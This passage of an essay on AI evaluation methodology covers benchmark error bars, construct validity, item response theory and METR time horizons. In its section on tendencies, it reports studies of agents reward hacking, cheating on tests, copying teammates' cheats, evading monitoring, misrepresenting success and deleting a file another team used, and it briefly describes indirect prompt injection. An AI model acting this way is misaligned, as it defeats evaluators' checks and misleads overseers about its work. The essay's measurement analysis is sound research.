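| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 |

Anand treats the six-judge figures as the main result, and they are the better guide because the other three judges were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of a judge already on the panel. Anand concludes that a single current judge cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of items. But the estimated ceiling is only 0.002 below that target, and its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above 0.8. A ceiling certainly exists, because the formula implies one whenever judges disagree about systems.

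Better marking methods can raise the ceiling. On matched MT-Bench material, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 when the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers replaced Anand's general instructions. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score produced a ceiling of 0.986, though with only 11 systems. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so evaluators who use this method should have each pair judged in both orders.

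Judges also differ in strictness. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), these differences accounted for over 94% of the variance of a model's MT-Bench score with the default settings. They cancel when one judge marks every system, but they matter a lot when someone compares scores from different judges or checks a score against a fixed threshold.

### The bias of the top score

When a developer keeps the best-scoring of 20 versions of a system, that version's score is inflated, and so is the top score on a leaderboard. Each model's score may be an unbiased estimate of its true average, but the highest score is probably partly due to a lucky draw of items. The bias is smaller when all the models are tested on the same items, because the draw then affects their scores in partly the same way.

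Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this "winner's curse" for SWE-bench Verified, using a February snapshot of results for 173 systems on its 500 programming tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the systems on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same system's score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to match the level of noise in a full set. The resulting estimate was 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

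To check the correction, the researchers picked winners using half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average size of the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Using more tasks would also reduce the bias, but halving it takes roughly four times as many.

Xu and colleagues also grouped systems whose plausible ranks overlapped. They used 80% ranges, which put 13 of the 173 systems in the leading group. With 95% ranges, the group grows to 24.

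The tasks come from only 12 software repositories, and tasks from the same repository may be related. The leading group had 12 systems when the researchers kept the mix of repositories approximately fixed in each draw, but four when they made the results of all tasks from a repository shift together. The estimated bias of the top score hardly changed.

This is surprising, since allowing for related items usually increases uncertainty. It can reduce uncertainty if the differences between two systems tend to cancel within each repository. But part of the drop probably comes from the method. The ordinary draws contained 268 tasks, which made them about 1.4 times as noisy as a full set, whereas the clustered version had the noise level of all 500. Twelve repositories are also too few for a reliable estimate, and Xu and colleagues call the clustered version a "stress test". It shows that the leading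 group depends heavily on how analysts assume the tasks were drawn, but it doesn't show that four systems are clearly ahead of the rest.

### What an error bar covers

A confidence interval of this kind covers chance in drawing items from the assumed distribution, but not error in choosing that distribution. If evaluators test model X on 100,000 random items from a distribution with 80% routine items, the model will score about 80%, with a margin of error of only 0.25 points. For a user whose items are half routine and half hard, the model's average is 57.5%. The interval is correct for the evaluators' p but very misleading for this user, unless someone reweights the results.

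Most fixed sets of items were not drawn from a defined distribution. Miller asks readers to suppose that the questions come from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems, and acknowledge that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation. An interval around a score on Humanity's Last Exam can at best describe how the score might vary if the organisers collected another set in the same way, again filtering out questions that models could answer. It does not indicate how well the model would do on expert academic questions in general. The intervals that the evaluation organisation METR puts around its estimates of AI ability also depend on its choice of tasks.

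The interval also leaves out other errors. Xu and colleagues point out that their analysis doesn't account for leaked test items, selective reporting, or the variation from generating new answers or rerunning the judges. Adding more items of the same kind would narrow their intervals but wouldn't correct a leak or a biased selection of results.

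## From performing tasks to having an ability

Suppose a system solves 90% of 2,000 logic puzzles drawn at random from a large task space. The margin of error is small, so the system will probably solve about 90% of further puzzles from the same space. Many people who see the score will conclude that the system can reason, a broader claim that also covers legal disputes, medical diagnoses and other work very different from the puzzles. Testing the system on another 2,000 puzzles would not provide better support for that claim.

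Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they began to test people. Hernández-Orallo describes tasks as measuring instruments, like thermometers, and abilities as constructs, which are properties that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from measurements. To measure reasoning, researchers have to define it, choose tasks that seem to require it, and then collect evidence that they do.

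### Carroll's definitions

The American psychologist John Carroll defined "task" and "ability" in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), for which he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data. For Carroll, a task is any activity that a person undertakes, in a suitable setting, to reach some specifiable kind of goal or end state. The task is cognitive if success depends critically on processing mental information correctly. An ability is the variation between individuals in how difficult a defined class of tasks can become before they stop succeeding, on occasions when all conditions seem favourable.

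For example, suppose Ana can repeat a string of nine digits from memory half the time, and Ben can do the same with six. Both would score close to 100% on a test of three-digit strings, but Ana would score far higher on a test of eight-digit strings. Their average scores depend on the task distribution, but the length each can repeat half the time stays the same.

Carroll's mention of favourable conditions matters a lot for AI. A low score is poor evidence of low ability if the person taking the test was tired, or if the model lacked a tool, ran out of time or refused the request, as Claude 4.6 Opus did with many of the altered mathematics problems.

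Hernández-Orallo points out that an ability is necessary for the tasks it covers but may not be sufficient. Driving a car, for instance, requires more than spatial ability, so someone who fails a driving test may still have excellent spatial ability. Passing the test is evidence of spatial ability only if nobody can pass without it. Such assumptions are fairly safe for people but often fail for machines.

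### Three views of what an ability is

On the simplest view, an ability is expected performance over a class of tasks. The universe score of generalizability theory is one such quantity. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) comes close to this view when it treats abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning tendencies to succeed that show up in many ways. The simplest view doesn't assume a hidden entity inside the system, and ordinary sampling can supply the evidence. However, if planning ability is just a high average on planning tasks, it can't explain that average. Any collection of items also has an average, even one that mixes chess openings with questions about apples, so something else has to show that a class of tasks belongs together.

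In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden took the much more demanding view that a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions, since temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. A tape measure's readings would correlate with people's weight, since tall people tend to be heavier, but on this view no correlation, however strong, would make it a valid measure of weight.

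The third view is older. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), eight years before Cronbach introduced generalizability theory. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. A network for anxiety might include the laws that anxious people sweat more before an exam, that they score higher on a certain questionnaire, and that a calming drug lowers their scores. Each law is a prediction that researchers can test. If enough of the predictions hold, researchers are justified in using the construct and in treating the questionnaire as a measure of it.

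| View | What "this system can plan" means | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | The system would do well on average over a defined class of planning tasks | A fair sample from that class | Does not explain success or reach beyond the class |
| Underlying cause | Something in the system produces its success, and differences in it produce differences in results | Experiments that change the supposed cause | Researchers have found few such causes for broad abilities |
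| Network of relations | The system's results fit a theory of how planning relates to other abilities and outcomes | Relations that the theory predicted, including weak or absent ones | A failed prediction does not show which part of the theory or test is wrong |

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that the network view suits language models best. Freiesleben writes that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Research on how models work internally has mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model adds numbers or represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben also considers a fourth account, by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, in which researchers validate particular interpretations and uses of a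 score. He objects that it gives little help in saying what a complex construct is.

His case against the causal view may be too pessimistic. Researchers can switch parts of a model on and off and rerun the same item, which nobody can do with a person. Qu and Gomes did something similar when they amplified certain components of a model, which corrected many of its errors on problems with a distracting clause. This is causal evidence about one step in solving school problems, though not about reasoning in general.

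Borsboom and colleagues object that few terms in psychology, if any, can be identified unambiguously by their place in a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks have been simple because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, while it is easy to run one model on many benchmarks. Each model can indeed be given more tests than a person can, but there are far fewer models than people. Many models are also versions of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

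### From sampled items to an explanation

A firm that wants a system to plan deliveries might test it on 200 van-routing puzzles and find that it solves 90% of them. To conclude that the system has planning ability, the firm has to take three steps.

It first has to generalise from the 200 puzzles to the whole task space. This requires a fair sample, a margin of error, and some assurance that the answers were not in the training data. Psychologists treat the fit between the items and the task as part of content validity, which also requires reasons for choosing these items and scoring them this way, so even a perfectly random sample would not be enough if the generator were badly designed.

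The firm then has to generalise to tasks outside the task space, such as scheduling staff or replanning after a road closes. Only results on such tasks can support this step. One check is concurrent validity, which means that scores correlate strongly with scores on a benchmark that another team independently built for the same task. A second is criterion validity, which means that scores predict an outcome somebody cares about. Here, systems with higher scores should cause fewer late deliveries.

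Finally, the firm has to show that planning ability explains the success. A system might do well on all of these tasks because its developers wrote a separate routine for each, or because wrong answers have a recognisable form. To exclude such explanations, researchers look for convergent evidence, which is a correlation between measures that should be related, and discriminant evidence, which is a weak correlation between measures that should not be. (Freiesleben attributes this pair of terms to Cronbach and Meehl, but Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced it in 1959.)

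Suppose that, across many systems, scores on multiple-choice planning questions correlate at 0.45 with planning in real projects and at 0.80 with scores on multiple-choice vocabulary questions. The planning questions then seem to measure how well a system handles multiple-choice tests more than how well it plans. The 0.45 alone would have looked like modest evidence that they measure planning. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods.

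Measurement error also limits how high a correlation can be. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.8 for one test and 0.7 for another, the correlation between the two tests will not normally exceed √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if they measure the same ability. A correlation of 0.7 between such tests is therefore excellent convergent evidence.

In Freiesleben's example, a researcher who wants to measure reasoning starts with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human abilities, which puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The researcher builds a benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing sequences or solving syllogisms, and defines the reasoning score as the weighted average of the benchmark scores.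 The reasoning score should then correlate with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. A benchmark that leaves out part of reasoning underrepresents the construct, and one that also rewards unrelated abilities overrepresents it.

Discriminant evidence is especially hard to get from language models because newer ones tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose four old models score around 30% on both planning and vocabulary, and four new ones score around 80% on both. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated and vary by only two points either side of the average. Across all eight models, the correlation is still 0.99, mostly because the new models are better than the old ones. Researchers would learn more by comparing models of similar age and size. Factor models can also separate some of these influences.

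A failed prediction is also difficult to interpret. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, contrary to what the human theory predicts. The memory test may be bad, or the theory may be wrong about language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because most benchmarks have had little validation. That is sensible at present, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark could never discover that abilities are organised differently in machines. Freiesleben starts with a human theory because readers understand "reasoning" in its human sense and draw conclusions from that, so the word becomes more misleading as a model departs further from the human pattern.

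### A short program with a near-average IQ

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the adult population, so about 40% of people would score lower. The program identified the type of each question and applied a rule that its programmers had written for that type after seeing similar questions.

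| Tests | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by Eysenck | 95 to 112.5, average 105.5 |
| A.C.E. IQ Test | 108 |
| Testedich IQ Test | 84 |
| IQ Test from Norway | 60 |
| IQ Test Labs | 59 |

The average depends heavily on the choice of tests. Two thirds of them belong to the Eysenck series, and if that series had counted as one test out of five, the average would have been about 83. The low scores on two of the other tests suggest that the rules covered fewer of their questions. It would have been reasonable to generalise from the sampled items to similar questions, but not to other tests, let alone to other work. Anyone can see how the program succeeded by reading the rules in its code, and Sanghi and Dowe stated that it was not intelligent.

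On the expected-performance view, the program had the ability to answer these types of question about as well as an average person. Calling this ability intelligence implies that the program could also do the other things that people with an IQ of 96 can do, but it could not follow a conversation, learn a job or find its way home.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, to have it take IQ tests. He proposed two levels. Programmers could see the types of test in advance at the first level but not at the second, and only a computer that passed the second would count as truly intelligent. Sanghi and Dowe's program had roughly passed the first level eight years earlier. Hernández-Orallo doubts that even passing the second would show that a computer is truly intelligent, because the psychologists could keep choosing tests that machines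 find hard and replace them whenever a machine passed.

### Why a human test may measure something else in a machine

IQ tests are useful for people because psychologists have spent a century finding out what else people with high scores tend to do well. Because those findings are about humans, we cannot assume they apply to an AI system that answers the same questions.

A comparison between two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to:

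P(result | ability, group) = P(result | ability)

If a person and a program have equal memory for events but the program can also store a million digits without error, a digit-span test is not invariant between them. Reaction times are another example. People who react faster when choosing between several options tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but Hernández-Orallo sees no reason to expect this of machines, whose speed depends on their hardware.

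In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo gives six reasons against using human tests directly on AI. The first is the lack of invariance. Another is that one person takes all the tests, but when people say that "AI" can do both A and B, they often mean that one system does A and another does B. Developers can also build a system specifically for a test, with far more practice material than any person could get through. Machines may use different resources, including uncounted human work such as labelling the data. Finally, many AI systems are components without a body or goals, and AI has some abilities that people lack.

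The chapter's remarks about language models date from around 2021, and its claim that they do not really understand questions is no longer a good guide to current models. The argument about separate systems is also weaker, because a single general model can now take nearly all of the tests. The lack of invariance remains, and contamination has become a bigger problem, since the training data of current models probably includes many of the published psychological tests.

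Human tests can also underestimate a machine. Most assume that the test-taker can read the instructions, so a system that can't read them may fail even if it has the ability being tested. Psychologists who study animals avoid this problem by using rewards instead of instructions, and they design separate versions of a test for dolphins and apes. An evaluator could likewise adapt a test to a machine, but would then have to validate the new version on machines.

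### Skill that prior knowledge or practice has bought

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a more general argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can buy almost any level of skill on a known task, either with prior knowledge that they build in or with unlimited practice data. A high level of skill therefore doesn't show that the system could acquire other skills. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some terms, the measure for each task is:

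difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet averages this over a range of tasks. If two systems begin with equally useful knowledge, one that learns a task after ten examples scores higher than one that needs ten million. He defines all the quantities by program length, as in Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

His benchmark, ARC, is a practical substitute. Each item shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every item has its own rule, and the few examples limit what a test-taker can learn from the item.

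One reply is that buyers want skill and have no reason to care where it came from. A hospital whose cases resemble the test cases can ignore Chollet's argument, at least until it has to treat a new disease. Another reply comes from psychology. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory counts both fluid and crystallised intelligence as broad abilities. Fluid intelligence is closer to what Chollet has in mind, while crystallised intelligence consists largely of acquired knowledge. Carroll's definition of ability also doesn't mention how a person acquired it. So practice can produce an ability, and Chollet's argument is best read as being about one ability, learning new things.

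The measure is also difficult to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how much useful information about a given item its training data contained. And if developers train a system on enough different tasks, it may begin to succeed on tasks nobody prepared it for. It would then have general ability, however much training that took. Chollet's argument counts against inferring general ability from a score on familiar tasks, but success on unfamiliar tasks could still be evidence of it.

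Scores on ARC itself have risen from about 5% for GPT-4o to 75.7% for a version of OpenAI's o3, a result reported in December 2024 by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. The o3 version scored 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public training items, so practice may have contributed. ARC Prize has since introduced harder versions of the benchmark. The third, ARC-AGI-3, is the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

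That result is harder to explain as skill gained from extensive training than a high IQ score is. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester, so it learned from less experience within each game than people did. Developers may have trained it on similar games, and the action count excludes any such experience. But models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, which has very different rules, and this is some further evidence of a wider ability. To judge how wide it is, evaluators would need unfamiliar tasks that aren't games, such as learning a firm's undocumented software from a few days of use.

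### What a system tends to do

Evaluators also use scores to infer tendencies, such as honesty or a willingness to cheat. A tendency is what a system does when it could do otherwise. An ability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, but no particular conditions count as favourable for a tendency, so a claim about a tendency depends even more on which situations the evaluators include and how they weight them.

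EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that models with similar abilities can have very different tendencies. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check without doing the intended work. The researchers fine-tuned two models on examples of it, then tested them on 13 kinds of exploit that were not in the training data. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%.

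In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal also reports that the 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

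These are average-case scores in which each scenario has a weight of 1/25. The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be chance. But a rate of 4%, about that of Claude Opus 5.5, could mean that an agent cheats in one run in 25 of every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others. The first agent would occasionally cheat in almost any situation, while the second would cheat only in one kind. If the scenarios were a random draw from a larger set, and each ran five times, the standard error would be about 1.8 points for the first agent and 4 points for the second. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. That is narrower than the second agent's would be, so either the model's cheating was spread over several scenarios or the interval was calculated without accounting for the differences between them.

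Very low rates also depend on how reliably evaluators detect cheating. If they wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, an agent that never cheated would get a rate of 1%, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks (hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files) with one another and with human review. This comparison provides convergent evidence that the measure works. An evaluator also has to separate cheating from carelessness. The agent that deleted the other team's file may not have realised that anyone needed it. Running the scenario again with a clear notice that the file was in use would help distinguish the two.

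Small changes in the situation can have large effects. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Under the standard instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so a benchmark that ignored cheating would have overstated their ability. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, although four models cheated more when told not to. Each cheating rate describes the models' tendency to cheat under particular instructions, not in general.

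An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When they moved to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty record. The tendency carried over to a new task but depended on what the agents had seen before. Testing agents alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same agents cheat in a team.

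People who read such rates often care most about situations with more at stake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that low-stakes cheating is a warning about high-stakes settings. Training experiments give this argument some support. In one, described in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm, and the models then cheated much more on tasks where it did serious harm. This shows that training can spread cheating from one kind of task to the other, but not that a finished model's rate on minor tasks predicts its rate on serious ones, since a model might be careless about files and very careful about medicine. Evaluators could test the prediction by ranking the 20 models on low-stakes scenarios and checking whether the order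 holds on high-stakes ones.

There is already evidence against the still wider claim that a model with a low cheating rate is generally safe. Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest on tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, although they cheated more than their rivals from OpenAI. Resistance to attack and a low tendency to cheat appear to be separate properties, so each needs its own measurements.

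To justify a claim about cheating in ordinary use, evaluators would first have to say which uses they mean, then draw scenarios from many more than 11 environments and vary the instructions, the stakes and the chance of being caught. They should also predict the rates in some environments before testing there. Records of real work are the closest comparison. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of monitoring evasion in about 2% and of misrepresented success in about another 2%. These behaviours only partly overlap with what Gray Swan counts, so the rates are not directly comparable. But the sample is about the size needed to estimate a true rate of 0.8% to within 0.2 percentage points, which would take roughly 7,600 independent sessions, and more if many of them came from the same users.

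## Estimating an ability from item results

Ana can repeat nine digits half the time and Ben can repeat six, whichever strings a tester picks. Their abilities are easy to compare because the length of a string is a ready-made measure of its difficulty, which most items lack. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed in the twentieth century for school and aptitude tests, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together from one table of results. "Ability" here means only a position on the resulting scale. Whether it should be called something like "reasoning" depends on the kinds of evidence described in the previous section.

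### The logistic curve

In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, each system has one number for its ability and each item has one number for its difficulty:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success follows a logistic curve, rising in an S shape from almost 0% to almost 100% as ability increases. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

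| Item difficulty | System with ability 0 | System with ability 1 | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

The better system's ability is one unit higher in every row, but its lead in raw score ranges from 3 to 23 points because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, about 2.7, on every item. The odds rise from 1 to 2.7 on items of difficulty 0, and from 0.05 to 0.135 on items of difficulty 3.

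Later versions add two more numbers per item. Discrimination is the steepness of the item's curve. On an item of difficulty 0, the two systems would score 50% and 88% if the discrimination were 2, and 50% and 62% if it were 0.5. A negative discrimination means that better systems do worse on the item, often because the official answer is wrong. The guessing parameter is the lowest chance of success, for instance 25% on a question with four options. A guessing parameter of 25% lifts the two scores at difficulty 3 from 5% and 12% to 29% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from 7 points to about 5.

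Evaluators don't know the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that make the observed results most probable. This method can compare systems that took different tests. Suppose system A scored 73% on an easy set, system B scored 50% on a hard set, and a third system scored 88% on the easy set and 50% on the hard one. The third system's log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) are about 2 on the easy set and 0 on the hard set, so the hard items are two units harder. A's log-odds on the easy set are about 1, which puts its ability one unit above the easy items. B's ability is level with the hard items, and so two units above the easy ones. B is therefore more able than A, although its raw score was 23 points lower.

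### One ability number is sometimes not enough

All of this assumes that each system has a single ability that applies to every item. Models X and Y from the first section don't fit that assumption. X solves 95% of routine items and 20% of hard ones, which implies that the hard items are 4.3 units harder. Y solves 85% and 50%, which implies a difference of only 1.7 units. On a single scale, the more able model should do better on both kinds of item, but X does better on routine items and Y does better on hard ones.

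A program will still produce an ability estimate for each system. When all systems take the same items, Rasch's version ranks them by number of correct answers. It would therefore put X first on a set with 80% routine items and Y first on a set with 50%, as the plain averages do. IRT can correct for a mix of easy and hard items when the systems differ in one ability, but it can't determine how much weight to give each of two different abilities.

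The usual formulas also assume that results are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with repeated runs in a study of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. If the runs had been independent, then after grouping them by system and item, about 60% of the groups would have contained only successes or only failures. The actual figure was 83%. Evidently, a system often has a particular strength or weakness on an item that its ability and the item's difficulty do not capture.

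Finally, IRT assumes measurement invariance, which often fails between people and machines, so difficulties estimated from people's results can be misleading for AI systems. The people or systems whose results are used to estimate the difficulties are called the reference population, and they usually also determine the zero of the scale. A system might have an ability of 3 when 0 is the average of older systems, and 0.5 after newer ones join the population. This change is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Kelvin, as long as the differences in difficulty between items stay the same.

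Makers of human tests can estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of thousands of people, while AI evaluators may have only a few dozen related systems. If every system fails an item, evaluators also can't tell how difficult it is, only that it is too difficult for those systems.

### Adaptive tests

An item that a system is almost certain to pass or fail gives little information about the system's ability. In Rasch's version, the information from an item is P × (1 − P), where P is the system's chance of success. It is highest, at 0.25, when P is 50%, and falls to 0.045 when the item's difficulty is three units above the system's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information), so 20 items with P at 50% give about the same standard error as 111 items that are three units too hard.

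Adaptive tests use this by choosing each item after seeing the answers so far. Suppose a system passes an item of difficulty 0, passes one of difficulty 1 and fails one of difficulty 2. The ability that makes these results most probable is about 1.8, so the next item should have a difficulty near 1.8. The estimate then rises to about 2.5 if the system passes that item or falls to 1.2 if it fails. The test continues until the standard error is small enough. (A system that has passed everything so far has no finite estimate, so a practical test starts with an assumption about the likely range.)

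A standard error of 0.3 requires about 45 items perfectly matched to the system's ability. If item difficulties are instead spread evenly from −3 to 3, it requires about 74 items for a system with ability 0 and 134 for one with ability 3. Matching therefore saves the most items for systems at the edge of the range, where the newest systems often are.

The share of correct answers on an adaptive test is almost useless as a measure of ability, because every system gets items that it passes about half the time. To get an average under p, evaluators have to use the curve to calculate the system's chance of success on every item in M, then weight those chances by p. This replaces most of the sampling with an assumption that the curve is right. The selection rule can also narrow a test without anyone noticing. If geometry questions have the highest discrimination, a program that selects items only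 for information will keep choosing geometry, so test designers usually set quotas for each subject. Evaluators also need to know every item's difficulty before the test begins, and they don't know it for new items.

### Human working time as a scale

An ability of 1.8 has no meaning outside its own scale. METR, the evaluation organisation, avoids this problem by replacing an item's estimated difficulty with the time people need to complete it, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take on items that the system completes with 50% probability. The system's own working time, which the horizon does not measure, is usually several times shorter.

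METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The items come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the items as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then attempts each item six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

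log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

Each system has its own constants a and b, where b is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. The horizon is the time at which the log-odds reach zero. For example, a system with a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 0.6 would pass 77% of 15-minute items and 23% of four-hour items. Its average would be 66% if 80% of the set took 15 minutes and the rest took four hours, and 50% if the set had equal numbers of each, but its horizon would be 60 minutes in both cases.

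Which system is better can still depend on the chosen success rate. The system in this example has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. A system with a 50% horizon of 45 minutes and b = 1 has an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, so it is behind at the 50% success rate but ahead at 80%. Such reversals disappear if all systems share one value of b. Nguyen and Fithian report that a shared value also predicts held-out results better on nearly all of their measures, so a reversal in the original estimates may be noise.

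METR's curve also depends on a task distribution. The 228 items belong to 79 families of related items, and each item's weight is divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 items counts four times as much as a single unrelated item. It would count 16 times as much if all items had equal weight, and the same if all families did. Nguyen and Fithian point out that each of these schemes corresponds to a different population of items.

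Kwa and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap. They draw families at random, allowing repeats, then items from each family, and then runs of each item. They fit the curve again and record the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval. Drawing whole families accounts for the correlation between related items.

### What the horizon still depends on

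Estimating a long horizon requires long items, and METR's first suite had few. In December 2025, the blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 items in the suite took people between one and four hours, the range where the best systems of that year had their horizons. A developer that happened to improve its system on a few kinds of work could therefore have raised the system's horizon a lot.

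METR then enlarged the suite from 170 items to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates for existing systems changed, which METR (2026) attributed mainly to the new items and random variation between runs, and slightly to new software for running the tests. Overall, METR thinks the choice of items matters more than the choice of statistical model.

The larger suite soon became too easy as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 passed so many items that few were left for estimating the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. New items this long are very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound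 AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour items would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

The human times are also estimates. For 29% of the 228 items, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. The other times come from only a few people, and the average leaves out everyone who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with these problems in mind. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as expected, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor and does not change the growth rate. An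 error that grew with item length could change the growth rate. For example, if METR's strongest professionals worked on the hardest items, those items would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The time people take on an item is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI system. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On items that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system that was equally likely to succeed on every item could have had the same average. A user who wants to know whether GPT-5 can do a particular two-hour job would learn more from what the items in each third have in common.

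Nguyen and Fithian estimated each item's difficulty from the systems' results and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's straight line can't represent this flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a flexible curve shared by all systems, predictions for held-out families improved on all 12 measures. The horizon estimates changed most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and hardly at all for the strongest systems.

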